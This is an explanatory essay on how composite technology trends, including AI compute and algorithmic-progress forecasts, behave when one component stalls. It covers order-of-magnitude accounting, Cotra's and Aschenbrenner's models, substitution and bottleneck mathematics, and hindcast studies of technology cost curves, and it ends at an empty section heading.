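# How composite technology trends fail when one component trend stops

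## Composite trends and how AI progress is added up

A composite trend is a trend in a quantity that is the product or sum of several separately measurable quantities, called its components. The number of transistors on a chip rose for decades because manufacturers made chips larger, drew finer lines on them and laid out the parts better. Artificial intelligence (AI) improved because developers bought more computing power and learned to get more out of it. Many forecasts of AI add up the growth from such sources.

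When a total has grown steadily because several components grew, it is hard to infer how the total will change once one of them stops. Its growth may slow by exactly the missing component's share. Engineers may instead make up the loss by moving their effort to the components that are still improving. Or the other components may slow down too, because they depended on the one that stopped.

### Counting in orders of magnitude

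Logarithms make composite trends easier to handle because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 is raised to get that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold gain is 2 OOMs and a threefold gain is about 0.5.

If a laboratory's training budget grows tenfold every four years and the computation it gets per dollar grows tenfold every eight, then after eight years the budget is 100 times larger, a dollar buys 10 times more computation, and the laboratory can do 1,000 times as much computation. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), that is 2 + 1 = 3. Yearly rates also add. The budget contributes 0.25 OOMs a year and cheaper computation 0.125, for a total of 0.375, or growth by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Doubling times do not add. One doubling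 is 0.30 OOMs, so the budget doubles every 1.2 years, computation per dollar every 2.4 years, and their product every 0.8 years.

Published figures come in all these forms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how fast developers are cutting the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the computation needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that it falls by a factor of four each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of three. In OOMs a year, the three rates are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.48, which are much closer together than they look in the original units.

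A component stalls when its growth rate falls to zero or close to it. A break is a lasting change in the growth rate of a component or of the total. On a logarithmic scale, the imaginary laboratory's total computation forms a straight line. Two thirds of the slope came from budget growth, but nobody could tell this from the line, which would look the same if all of it had. The difference matters only once the budget stops growing, and the graph up to that point can't show how much the total will slow.

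### Cotra's three components

Forecasters were separating AI's growth into component trends before 2020. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is itself the product of a developer's spending and the number of operations each dollar buys. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a forum series on computing power and AI, reports that Carey separated these two factors in 2018, extrapolated the spending, and concluded that its growth would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

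The most influential model of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who released a *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020 and warned that its numbers were not final. Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" AI model, whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Half of the forecast estimates how many operations this training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra based the guesses on biology. The lowest, with a median of about 10^28 operations, starts from the computation a human brain performs up to the age of 32, and the highest, about 10^41, starts from all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution.

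For the other half, supply, Cotra multiplied operations per dollar, dollars per training run, and the factor by which better algorithms stretch each operation. Each follows a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. Epoch AI's summary of the report (2022) gives the main rates. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by 6 orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the computation required about every two to three years, up to a total reduction of 2 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on which biological guess is used.

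Cotra's model therefore includes a stall in spending growth. It starts with a training run costing $1 billion in 2025 and has a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. That ceiling was about $233 billion in 2021, based on the figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which leaves just under eight doublings, or about sixteen years. Economic growth raises the ceiling a little in the meantime. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra put at 3% a year, so spending growth drops from 0.15 OOMs a year to about 0.01.

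The model gave a probability of roughly 8% that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra settled on 2050 as a median date. That date was very sensitive to the rates. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, fed the model with answers from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction. They expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but the median still moved to about 2090. (The superforecasters had answered somewhat different questions, and most would probably have rejected the model itself.)

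Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared the components of Cotra's forecast with later data and found Cotra fairly close on spending and the price of computation. But Cotra had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year rather than the roughly 1.3-fold the model assumed. That is 0.48 OOMs a year against 0.11, so this component alone made the forecast nearly 2 OOMs too low over five years. Cotra had said that this part of the model had received the least thought.

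Epoch AI kept the structure when it built a successor model in 2023. For each year, the model multiplies investment, operations per dollar and algorithmic progress, and checks whether the product exceeds a requirement. This product is called effective compute, which is the training compute a developer would need for the same performance if algorithms had not improved. The model limits investment and algorithmic progress with the function κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l)), where v is the extrapolated value and l is the limit. The function returns almost exactly v when v is much smaller than l, returns 63% of l when v equals l, and never exceeds l. With this method, faster growth rates and a different way of estimating the requirement, the median date was 2029.

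### Aschenbrenner's count

A simpler version reached a wide public through *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, is subtitled "Counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). The chapter starts with the four years between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), when AI went, in Aschenbrenner's comparison, from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. It adds up the OOMs behind that change, projects a similar number for the next four years, and concludes that another jump of the same size is likely by the end of 2027. Such a jump could produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

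The table gives both counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Cotra's yearly rates are converted from halving and doubling times, and Aschenbrenner did not split compute into spending and price.

| Component | Cotra, per year from 2025 | Cotra's ceiling | Aschenbrenner, per year | Aschenbrenner, 2019–2023 | Aschenbrenner, 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.15 | 1% of GDP | – | – | – |
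| Operations per dollar | 0.12 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Training compute (product of the two above) | 0.27 | – | about 0.5 | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.09–0.15 | 2–5 | about 0.5 | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 0.36–0.42 | – | about 1 | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | – | – | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Aschenbrenner's yearly rates of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) each for compute and algorithms add up to 4 OOMs over four years, one short of his best guess. The extra OOM has to come from compute or algorithms growing faster than trend; he considers 2 further OOMs of compute very likely and 3 plausible. Growth was also above trend between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, about twice the long-run rate. Some 2 OOMs of that came between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI moved from a small experiment to a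 whole data centre, a step Aschenbrenner describes as unusual. Repeating the full gain of 4.5 to 6 OOMs therefore requires growth faster than the long-run trends.

The range of 3 to 6 comes from adding the two low figures to get one end and the two high figures to get the other. These outer limits are correct, but if compute and algorithms vary independently, both are unlikely to land at the same extreme, so values near the middle of the range deserve more weight than values near the ends.

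"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Examples are further training on human ratings, letting the model reason step by step before it answers, and giving it tools such as a web browser. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems, and he cites an Epoch AI survey that found typical gains of 5 to 30 times (0.7 to 1.5 OOMs) from such techniques on many benchmarks. He leaves unhobbling out of the total because it is hard to put on the same scale, but he guesses that it matters about as much as the other two.

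The essay is also less of a straight-line forecast than its slogan suggests. Aschenbrenner warns that developers are running out of internet text to train on, which could stall progress. An addendum predicts that growth will slow severalfold after the early 2030s because by then training budgets will be near the limit of what companies or countries can pay, chips will already be fully specialised for AI, and most of the available talent will already work in the field. Cotra and Aschenbrenner both expected components to slow down, but they differed over how fast the components would grow first and whether AI would get far enough before the slowdown.

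### What the sum takes for granted

An additive extrapolation is a forecast that projects each component's growth in OOMs and adds the results. The addition is valid only under certain conditions, the first of which is that the components share a unit. Compute is measured in operations, which anyone with access to the hardware can count. Algorithmic efficiency has no natural unit, so researchers choose a task and a level of performance, find how much computation an old and a new method need to reach it, and take the ratio. The result depends on the task and, to some extent, on who interprets the study. From the same study of image recognition, Aschenbrenner gives about 0.5 OOMs a year and Epoch AI's 2023 model gives 0.4. The older study that Cotra relied on found that the computation needed halved every 16 months, which is 0.23 OOMs a year. Converting unhobbling into OOMs is looser still.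 Forecasting abilities from OOMs also requires assuming that each OOM of effective compute keeps producing a similar improvement.

The components must also not overlap, or the sum counts some gains twice. Aschenbrenner infers part of the algorithmic progress from the falling price of using models of a given quality, but that price also falls when chips get cheaper, and cheaper chips already count toward compute. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this double counting by dividing out the decline in hardware prices before they called the remainder algorithmic. Algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling could also overlap, since both are improvements in software and a new training method may count as either.

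Two components can be distinct without being independent, because progress in one may contribute to progress in the other. This is called coupling, and Aschenbrenner's essay contains an example. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a better rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. Aschenbrenner estimates that this discovery gave about a threefold gain for a model the size of GPT-3 and more for larger ones, so the size of the algorithmic gain depends on how much compute is available. He also expects efficiency gains to get harder to find and laboratories to compensate by spending more on the search. That money comes from the same companies that pay for the chips. Simply adding AI's components together assumes they are independent, but how strongly they are coupled has to be measured.

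Finally, each component has to keep growing at the same rate for the whole forecast. This is a modest assumption over four years, and Aschenbrenner defends it by pointing to more than a decade of steady algorithmic gains and to data-centre investments already under way. Over several decades it is false for spending, which cannot outgrow the economy forever. Cotra and Epoch AI therefore gave each component its own ceiling, but in both models a component that reaches its ceiling does not affect the growth rates of the others.

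## What follows mathematically when one component stops

A hypothetical machine has two components, A and B. Throughout its measured history, its performance has grown by 0.4 OOMs a year, a factor of about 2.5, or 10,000-fold every ten years. In year 0, component A stops improving permanently. Ten years later, the machine may be 100 times better than in year 0, 10 times better, twice as good, or no better at all, depending on how A and B combine.

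### Independent products

Suppose first that performance is the product of two components, Q = A × B, and that neither affects the other. The number of transistors on a chip is such a product, equal to the chip's area times the number of transistors per unit of area. Orders of magnitude (OOMs) add when quantities are multiplied, so Q grows at the rate g = a + b, where a and b are the growth rates of A and B in OOMs a year.

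If A and B each contribute 0.2 OOMs a year, total growth slows from 0.4 to 0.2 OOMs a year when A stops. Five years later the machine is 10 times better instead of 100, and after ten years it is 100 times better instead of 10,000. The growth rate falls by A's share of it, s = a/(a + b), which is one half here.

The delay to a fixed target follows from the same share. Say the target is R years away at the old rate, so the distance left is R(a + b) OOMs. At the rate b this takes R(a + b)/b years, which equals R/(1 − s). Subtracting the original R years leaves

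delay = R × s/(1 − s).

If s is one half, the delay equals the original wait, so a target ten years away takes twenty years to reach. The delay grows faster than the share does. Losing a quarter of the growth makes the wait a third longer, losing two thirds triples it, and losing nine tenths makes it ten times as long. The imaginary laboratory described earlier got two thirds of its growth from its budget, so if the budget froze at the outset, its thousandfold gain in computation would take 24 years instead of 8. A stall lengthens only the time remaining, so one that began two years before the target date would delay the laboratory by four years.

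If a component slows without stopping, s is the share of total growth that is lost. In Cotra's model, total growth of 0.36 to 0.42 OOMs a year falls by about 0.14 when spending reaches its ceiling. If the other components were still growing at their 2025 rates, the remaining distance would take 1.5 to 1.6 times as long to cover.

### Sums

Costs add up instead of multiplying. The price of electricity from a coal plant, for instance, is the cost of the fuel plus the costs of building and running the plant. Let the imaginary machine cost 100, with 50 for part A and 50 for part B, and let both parts get cheaper by 0.4 OOMs a year. The total then gets cheaper at that rate too. Once A stalls, the cost after t years is

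C = 50 + 50 × 10^(−0.4t),

which is 70 after one year, 58 after two, 50.5 after five and 50.005 after ten.

At first this behaves like the independent product. A sum's rate of decline is the average of its parts' rates, weighted by their current shares of the cost, so when A stalls at half the cost, the decline initially slows by half. A's share then grows to 72% after one year, 86% after two and 99% after five, when further progress on B hardly matters. If a part accounts for a fraction w of the cost when it stalls, the total can improve by at most a factor of 1/w, in this case 2, while the stall lasts. The delay formula no longer applies to targets beyond that limit, because they can't be reached until A starts improving again.

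Computing time adds up in the same way, and computer scientists call the result Amdahl's law. In the 1960s some engineers expected the next big gains in speed to come from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) objected that about 40% of executed instructions were housekeeping, mostly moving data around. These instructions had to run one after another. A dedicated system might halve that fraction but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors could speed up only the rest, so throughput could reach at most five to seven times that of a single processor.

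The 1967 paper has no equations. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version. If a fraction f of the running time becomes S times faster and the rest stays as it is, then

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/S),

which approaches 1/(1 − f) as S grows. With 99% of a program able to run in parallel, 16 processor cores make it 14 times faster, 256 cores 72 times and 1,024 cores 91 times. The ceiling is 100.

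The ceiling on speedup rises if designers resume improving the slow part. Hill and Marty considered chips on which one large core handles the serial steps, and assumed that a core needs four times the resources to run twice as fast. Enlarging the core is an inefficient use of resources for the core alone, but it raises the best speedup of the largest chip from 91 to 531. Justin Rattner of Intel also noted, in a caption to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, that the serial part can become negligible when people use parallel machines for larger problems. A floor on cost or running time therefore applies only to a fixed product or task.

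### Bottlenecks

Some components can't make up for each other at all. If the machine performs only as well as its worse component, Q = min(A, B), then both must have been growing at 0.4 OOMs a year, and when A stops growing, Q does too. By year 10, B is 10,000 times better than in year 0, but the machine has not improved.

Most real cases lie somewhere between the bottleneck and the product. Economists place them on this range with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of the inputs changes by 1%. With equal weights the formula is

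Q = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

In a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function with equal weights on components A and B, σ measures how easily one component can substitute for the other. As σ approaches 0, the function approaches the bottleneck case, where the smaller component sets the output. At σ = 1, it becomes √(A × B), so two components that each grow at 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year contribute 0.2 OOMs a year each, and these contributions add, as in the independent product. At σ = ½, it becomes the harmonic mean of A and B, which matches the sum-of-costs case if the costs are 1/A and 1/B.

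Whenever σ is below 1, the components are complements and a stall in A puts a ceiling on the total, however good B becomes. In the example, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the level at the stall. That is 1.35 for σ = 0.3, 2 for σ = 0.5, 16 for σ = 0.8 and 512 for σ = 0.9. With σ = 0.9, the machine is 32 times better after ten years, compared with 100 times if the total were a product of the components, so a ceiling can take a long time to become obvious.

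When σ is above 1, the components are substitutes, and the stall does much less damage. With σ = 2, the machine is about 2,550 times better after ten years. B gradually comes to dominate the total, whose growth returns to B's full rate of 0.4 OOMs a year. The stall permanently lowers the total by a factor of 4, which delays reaching a target by a year and a half, no matter how far away the target is.

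The gap between a component's share and the damage from losing it is familiar in economics. By a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, a 1% fall in one industry's productivity lowers an economy's output by that industry's sales as a percentage of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, though losing much of the electricity would plainly be worse. Hulten's rule is a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes. In the simplest economy they analyse, where workers can't move between industries, the next term is

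½ × λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ) × x²,

where λ is the industry's share and x is the change in the natural logarithm of its productivity. The term vanishes at σ = 1, which is why the share rule is exact for a product. For complements it is negative, and it grows with the square of the shock.

A stall is a shock that grows every year, because the component falls further behind its old trend. In the sum of costs, the share rule gives a total of 63% of trend after one year, while the true figure is 57%. After five years, the rule gives 10% and the true figure is 2%. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the second-order effect raised the impact of the 1970s oil crisis from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

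The effect of a stalled component also depends on whether workers can move between tasks. Suppose a factory makes bicycles that each need one frame and one pair of wheels, and each part takes half the labour. If frame builders and wheel builders can't do each other's jobs, the slower workshop limits output, so a stall in frame building stops all growth. If everyone can do both jobs, the labour for a bicycle is the time for the frame plus the time for the wheels. As wheel-making gets faster, the factory can move people to frames and still double its output. Whether a stalled component stops all growth therefore depends partly on how the work is organised and how much time people have to adjust.

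Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that most US productivity growth since 1950 depended on continued automation, even though automation's measured contribution was zero. The measured contribution is zero because a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine at the moment when both cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves, and is counted as the effect of better machines. Yet when Jones and Tonetti froze the set of automated tasks at its 1950 state and let everything else improve as it had, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 disappeared. Their model treats tasks as "weak links", with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.3, so if every task but one produced infinite output, the total would only equal the output of the remaining task. The exact percentage deserves little trust, since the draft is preliminary and the list of automated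 tasks came from queries to ChatGPT, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. When machines improve only on a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit growth.

### Coupled products

A stall can also do more than its share of damage when the components multiply. Suppose again that Q = A × B and that A grows at rate a, but part of B's growth now comes from A:

b = b₀ + c × a.

Here b₀ is the growth B would have by itself, and c is the coupling coefficient, the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) B gains for each OOM of A. When A stops, the total loses A's direct contribution, a, and another c × a through B, so the loss is (1 + c) times A's share.

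If A and B each grow at 0.2 OOMs a year, as in the independent product, and c = 0.5, then half of B's growth depends on A. When A stalls, B slows to 0.1 and total growth falls from 0.4 to 0.1 OOMs a year, so the machine is only 10 times better ten years later. Total growth falls by three quarters, even though A's own growth was only half of it. In the delay formula, (1 + c)s replaces s, so the target that was ten years away now takes forty. If c = 1, all of B's growth depends on A, and total growth stops when A stalls.

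The second part of the loss may come late. If B can keep its pace for three years using what A has already made possible, the total grows at 0.2 OOMs a year until year 3, then at 0.1, and reaches a factor of 20 by year 10. Anyone who measured the loss during those three years would conclude that the components were independent.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* reports that better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware to progress in chess programs and in two kinds of solver for logical and planning problems. This would be an odd coincidence if algorithms improved through theoretical insight alone, but it would make sense if hardware drove the algorithms, either because some methods work only on fast machines or because testing new methods takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI adopts this explanation only tentatively, and similar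 rates are weak evidence for it, since two unrelated processes can also progress at the same speed. If this explanation is right, a halt in hardware would eventually stop much of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms.

Substitution is the opposite case, with a negative c. When A stops improving, the engineers and money that went into it may move to B, which then speeds up. With c = −0.5, B rises from 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs a year after the stall, and the machine is 1,000 times better by year 10. With c = −1, B makes up the whole loss, so someone who looks only at the total wouldn't notice that A had stopped.

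### How interdependent parts set the pace

In a coupled product, progress in one component helps another. Components can also hinder each other, because a change in one forces changes in its neighbours. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) works out how this affects a technology's rate of improvement.

In the model, a technology has n components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Each component affects d components, including itself. Innovation happens by trial and error. Someone picks a component at random, draws new random costs for every component it affects, and keeps the new costs only if their sum is lower than the sum of the old ones.

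With a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new draw beats the current cost c with probability c and then saves c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is c²/2, so the cost ends up falling in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. Improvements get rarer as the design gets better. When d components have to change together, the chance of a good draw shrinks much faster, roughly as c^d, because one bad cost can spoil the whole set. The result is

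cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and equals 1 for evenly spread costs. Each OOM of attempts therefore takes 1/(γd) OOMs off the cost. The number of components, n, doesn't affect this exponent. With γd = 3, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in industrial data. If attempts themselves increase by 0.4 OOMs a year, the cost falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, by 0.4 OOMs a year with γd = 1 but only 0.1 with γd = 4.

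Real designs are uneven, and a few components that are hard to improve can hold back the rest. Engineers can improve a component by changing it or by changing another component that affects it. In the long run, how fast it improves depends on which of these changes affects the fewest components. The pace of the whole technology depends on the component for which this minimum number is largest. McNerney and colleagues call that largest minimum the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the exponent.

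The slowest component to improve also comes to dominate the cost, as a stalled component does in a sum, although here it still improves occasionally. In one simulated design with seven components, the easiest way to improve the slowest component disturbed four parts, while the easiest way to improve the next slowest disturbed two. The design's cost stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped steeply when an attempt to improve the slowest component succeeded. In a design with four equally slow components, their improvements averaged out and the cost fell smoothly. So when one component improves much more slowly than the rest, a flat stretch in the technology's cost may be a real stall or a long wait between improvements.

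McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than random draws. They also concede that engineers often redesign the connections between parts, which their model holds fixed. If d* changes, the slope should change too, so a technology could break from its trend even if no single component had become harder to improve.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the central prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. To measure interdependence in technologies as different as batteries and medical scanners, they read 60 patents for words that engineers use when one part causes trouble for another, such as "prevent" in preventing a capacitor's fluid from leaking onto its neighbours. They then counted six such keywords in the patents for each technology. Technologies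 with fewer keywords tended to improve faster. The rate of improvement had a correlation of +0.56 with the inverse of the count (p = 0.002), which accounts for about a third of the variation between technologies. However, keyword counts are a crude measure, and the study compares different technologies rather than following one as its design changes.

### Why a straight line hides the structure

The table gives the imaginary machine's performance as a multiple of its level in year 0, when A stalls.

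| How A and B combine | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structure, no stall | 2.5 | 6.3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Substitutes, σ = 2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Product, effort moves to B (c = −0.5) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Independent product | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Complements, σ = 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Coupled product, c = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
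| Sum of costs | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the stall, all of these machines improved along the same straight line. As long as A and B are equal, ½A^ρ + ½B^ρ is A^ρ, so Q = A whatever the value of σ. Even a longer record of steady growth would therefore not let us estimate the elasticity.

Measuring the components separately while both grow steadily doesn't show how much B's growth depends on A's. A and B both grew at 0.2 OOMs a year in the independent product and in the coupled product. The coupling coefficient, c, divides B's growth into a part that needs A and a part that doesn't, but the data contain only their total. To estimate c, someone has to find a time when A's growth changed and see what happened to B's growth afterward, which is impossible if A has never faltered.

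If the components have grown at different speeds, their shares of spending can indicate whether they are complements or substitutes. The faster-growing component's share shrinks if they are complements and grows if they are substitutes. Jones and Tonetti observe that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously, and they take this as a sign that computers and other inputs are complements. The inference needs further assumptions, because technological change that favours one input can shift the shares in the same way.

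For AI laboratories, estimates of σ depend on the modeller's assumptions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ between researchers' labour and the computation they use, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58, well into the range of substitutes, when they counted raw computation. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models that computation could support, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and so points to a strict bottleneck. Both estimates rest on thin data, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computation for research as for training. Other modellers choose a value without estimating it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence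 Explosion* (2026), for example, assumes that the tasks of AI research are complements.

The effect of a stall takes time to detect because real trends are noisy. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year adds the average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the typical shock to the imaginary machine is 0.2 OOMs a year, the accumulated noise after n years is about 0.2 × √n. If an observer knew the old slope exactly, the shortfall caused by a drop from 0.4 to 0.2 OOMs a year would take four years to reach twice the noise. By the same standard, the observer would need sixteen years to tell the independent product from the coupled one, because their slopes after the stall differ by only 0.1 OOMs a year.

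## Forecast tests on datasets of many technologies

Researchers can learn how often steady trends break only from historical records. Several groups have collected performance curves, which are time series of a technology's cost or performance, and run hindcasts on them. In a hindcast, a researcher makes a forecast using only the data up to some past year and scores it against what happened next.

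### The datasets

Most of these tests draw on the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute, largely from published figures. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses 62 technologies from it, including transistors, solar power and beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each.

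One study compared six forecasting rules. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles. The other four rules predicted cost from annual production, from cumulative production a year earlier, or from two variables together.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Among the remaining rules, the choice of rule mattered only about a tenth as much as the choice of technology. The errors were large. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in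 2030. The expected error was a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and a factor of about five for 2030.

Christopher Magee's group at MIT collected a second set of curves, which mostly track technical performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) covers 28 technologies, and in every one a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 70% of the variation. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the yearly rates, which run from 3.1% for electric motors to 65% for optical telecommunications, or 0.013 to 0.28 OOMs a year.

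These fits can make progress look steadier than it was. Some of the series have only five points, and the researchers fitted the slope only to points that broke a record. A stalled technology sets no new records, so a stall at the end of its history adds no points that could flatten the line.

### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond used their random-walk model to derive a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes uses their average as the estimated rate of change and projects the latest cost forward at that rate for h years.

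The forecast misses partly because h new shocks will arrive before the target year. The variances of independent shocks add, so together they contribute hK². The estimated rate is also slightly wrong, because the m past changes contained shocks too. Averaging m shocks leaves a variance of K²/m. Projecting the rate over h years multiplies its error by h and the variance of that error by h², which contributes h²K²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the total is

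error variance = K² × (h + h²/m).

Most of the forecast error comes from new shocks when the horizon is short, and from misjudging the trend when the horizon (h) is longer than the record (m).

The price of a transistor fell by 0.217 OOMs a year in the 38 years of Farmer and Lafond's data, with yearly shocks of about 0.104 OOMs. If a forecaster has ten years of prices and looks five years ahead, the forecast is a fall of 1.09 OOMs, which makes transistors 12 times cheaper. The m in the formula counts yearly changes, and ten prices give only nine, so the error variance is 0.104² × (5 + 25/9). Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.29 OOMs, or a factor of about 2.

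Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added this persistence to the model and chose its strength to match the errors, the predictions agreed well with the data at nearly all horizons.

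With this correction, the standard deviation of the transistor forecast rises to 0.38 OOMs (a factor of 2.4). The usual 95% range, two standard deviations either way, runs from 2 times cheaper to about 70 times cheaper. This range still assumes that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same nine changes would raise the expected squared error by a further third.

### Time or production

If Wright's law is right, growth in production drives costs down, so a stall in production will slow the decline, whereas under Moore's law costs will keep falling at the same rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on 51 technologies. The Wright's law forecasts used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, but were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts.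 The two laws' forecast errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

Wright's law and the time trend give similar results because cumulative production also grew roughly exponentially. For transistors, it grew by 0.253 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and in the fitted Wright's law each OOM increase in cumulative production lowers the price by 0.85 OOMs. Multiplying the two gives a price fall of 0.215 OOMs a year, almost exactly the rate in the time trend.

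The laws would give different forecasts only if production stopped growing. If manufacturers had held their yearly output of transistors constant, cumulative production would have grown about 9-fold over the next ten years. Wright's law would then predict that transistors became 6 times cheaper, and Moore's law about 145 times. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their database, so the hindcasts can't show which law is more accurate in this case.

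Better evidence comes from times when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites research on World War II, when governments suddenly ordered far more of many products. The extra demand did bring prices down, as Wright's law implies, but a simple time trend predicted prices about as well. Magee and colleagues found that in 9 of their 28 technologies, performance had only a weak power-law relationship with the number of patents, though it still improved exponentially with time. This is mild evidence against strong coupling between effort and progress, since patents are a loose measure of effort.

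Forecasters who use Wright's law must decide which technologies' production to count as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this choice matters for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. The core of an electrolyser, called the stack, has two main types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Atouife and Jenkins assume that each doubling of cumulative capacity cuts the cost of a stack by 20%. PEM starts with about 24 gigawatts of cumulative capacity, nearly all of it alkaline, if the two types learn from each other, but with only its own 1 gigawatt if they learn separately.

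Cutting the cost of a PEM stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes 3.1 doublings of experience, or an 8.6-fold increase. Starting from 1 gigawatt, the industry reaches $300 at about 9 gigawatts, after spending roughly $3 billion on stacks. Starting from 24 gigawatts, with the same learning rate and starting cost, it reaches $300 at about 200 gigawatts, after spending roughly $60 billion, or twenty times as much.

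The same assumption determines the effect of a stall. If customers stopped ordering PEM machines, PEM would keep getting cheaper under shared learning as long as alkaline production grew, but not under separate learning. Atouife and Jenkins suspect that some but not all knowledge passes between the two types, and they recommend running forecasts under several structures. They also point out that the structure can change, because trade barriers may divide an industry whose firms used to learn from each other, and historical data would then reflect a coupling that no longer exists.

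### Whether breaks are rare

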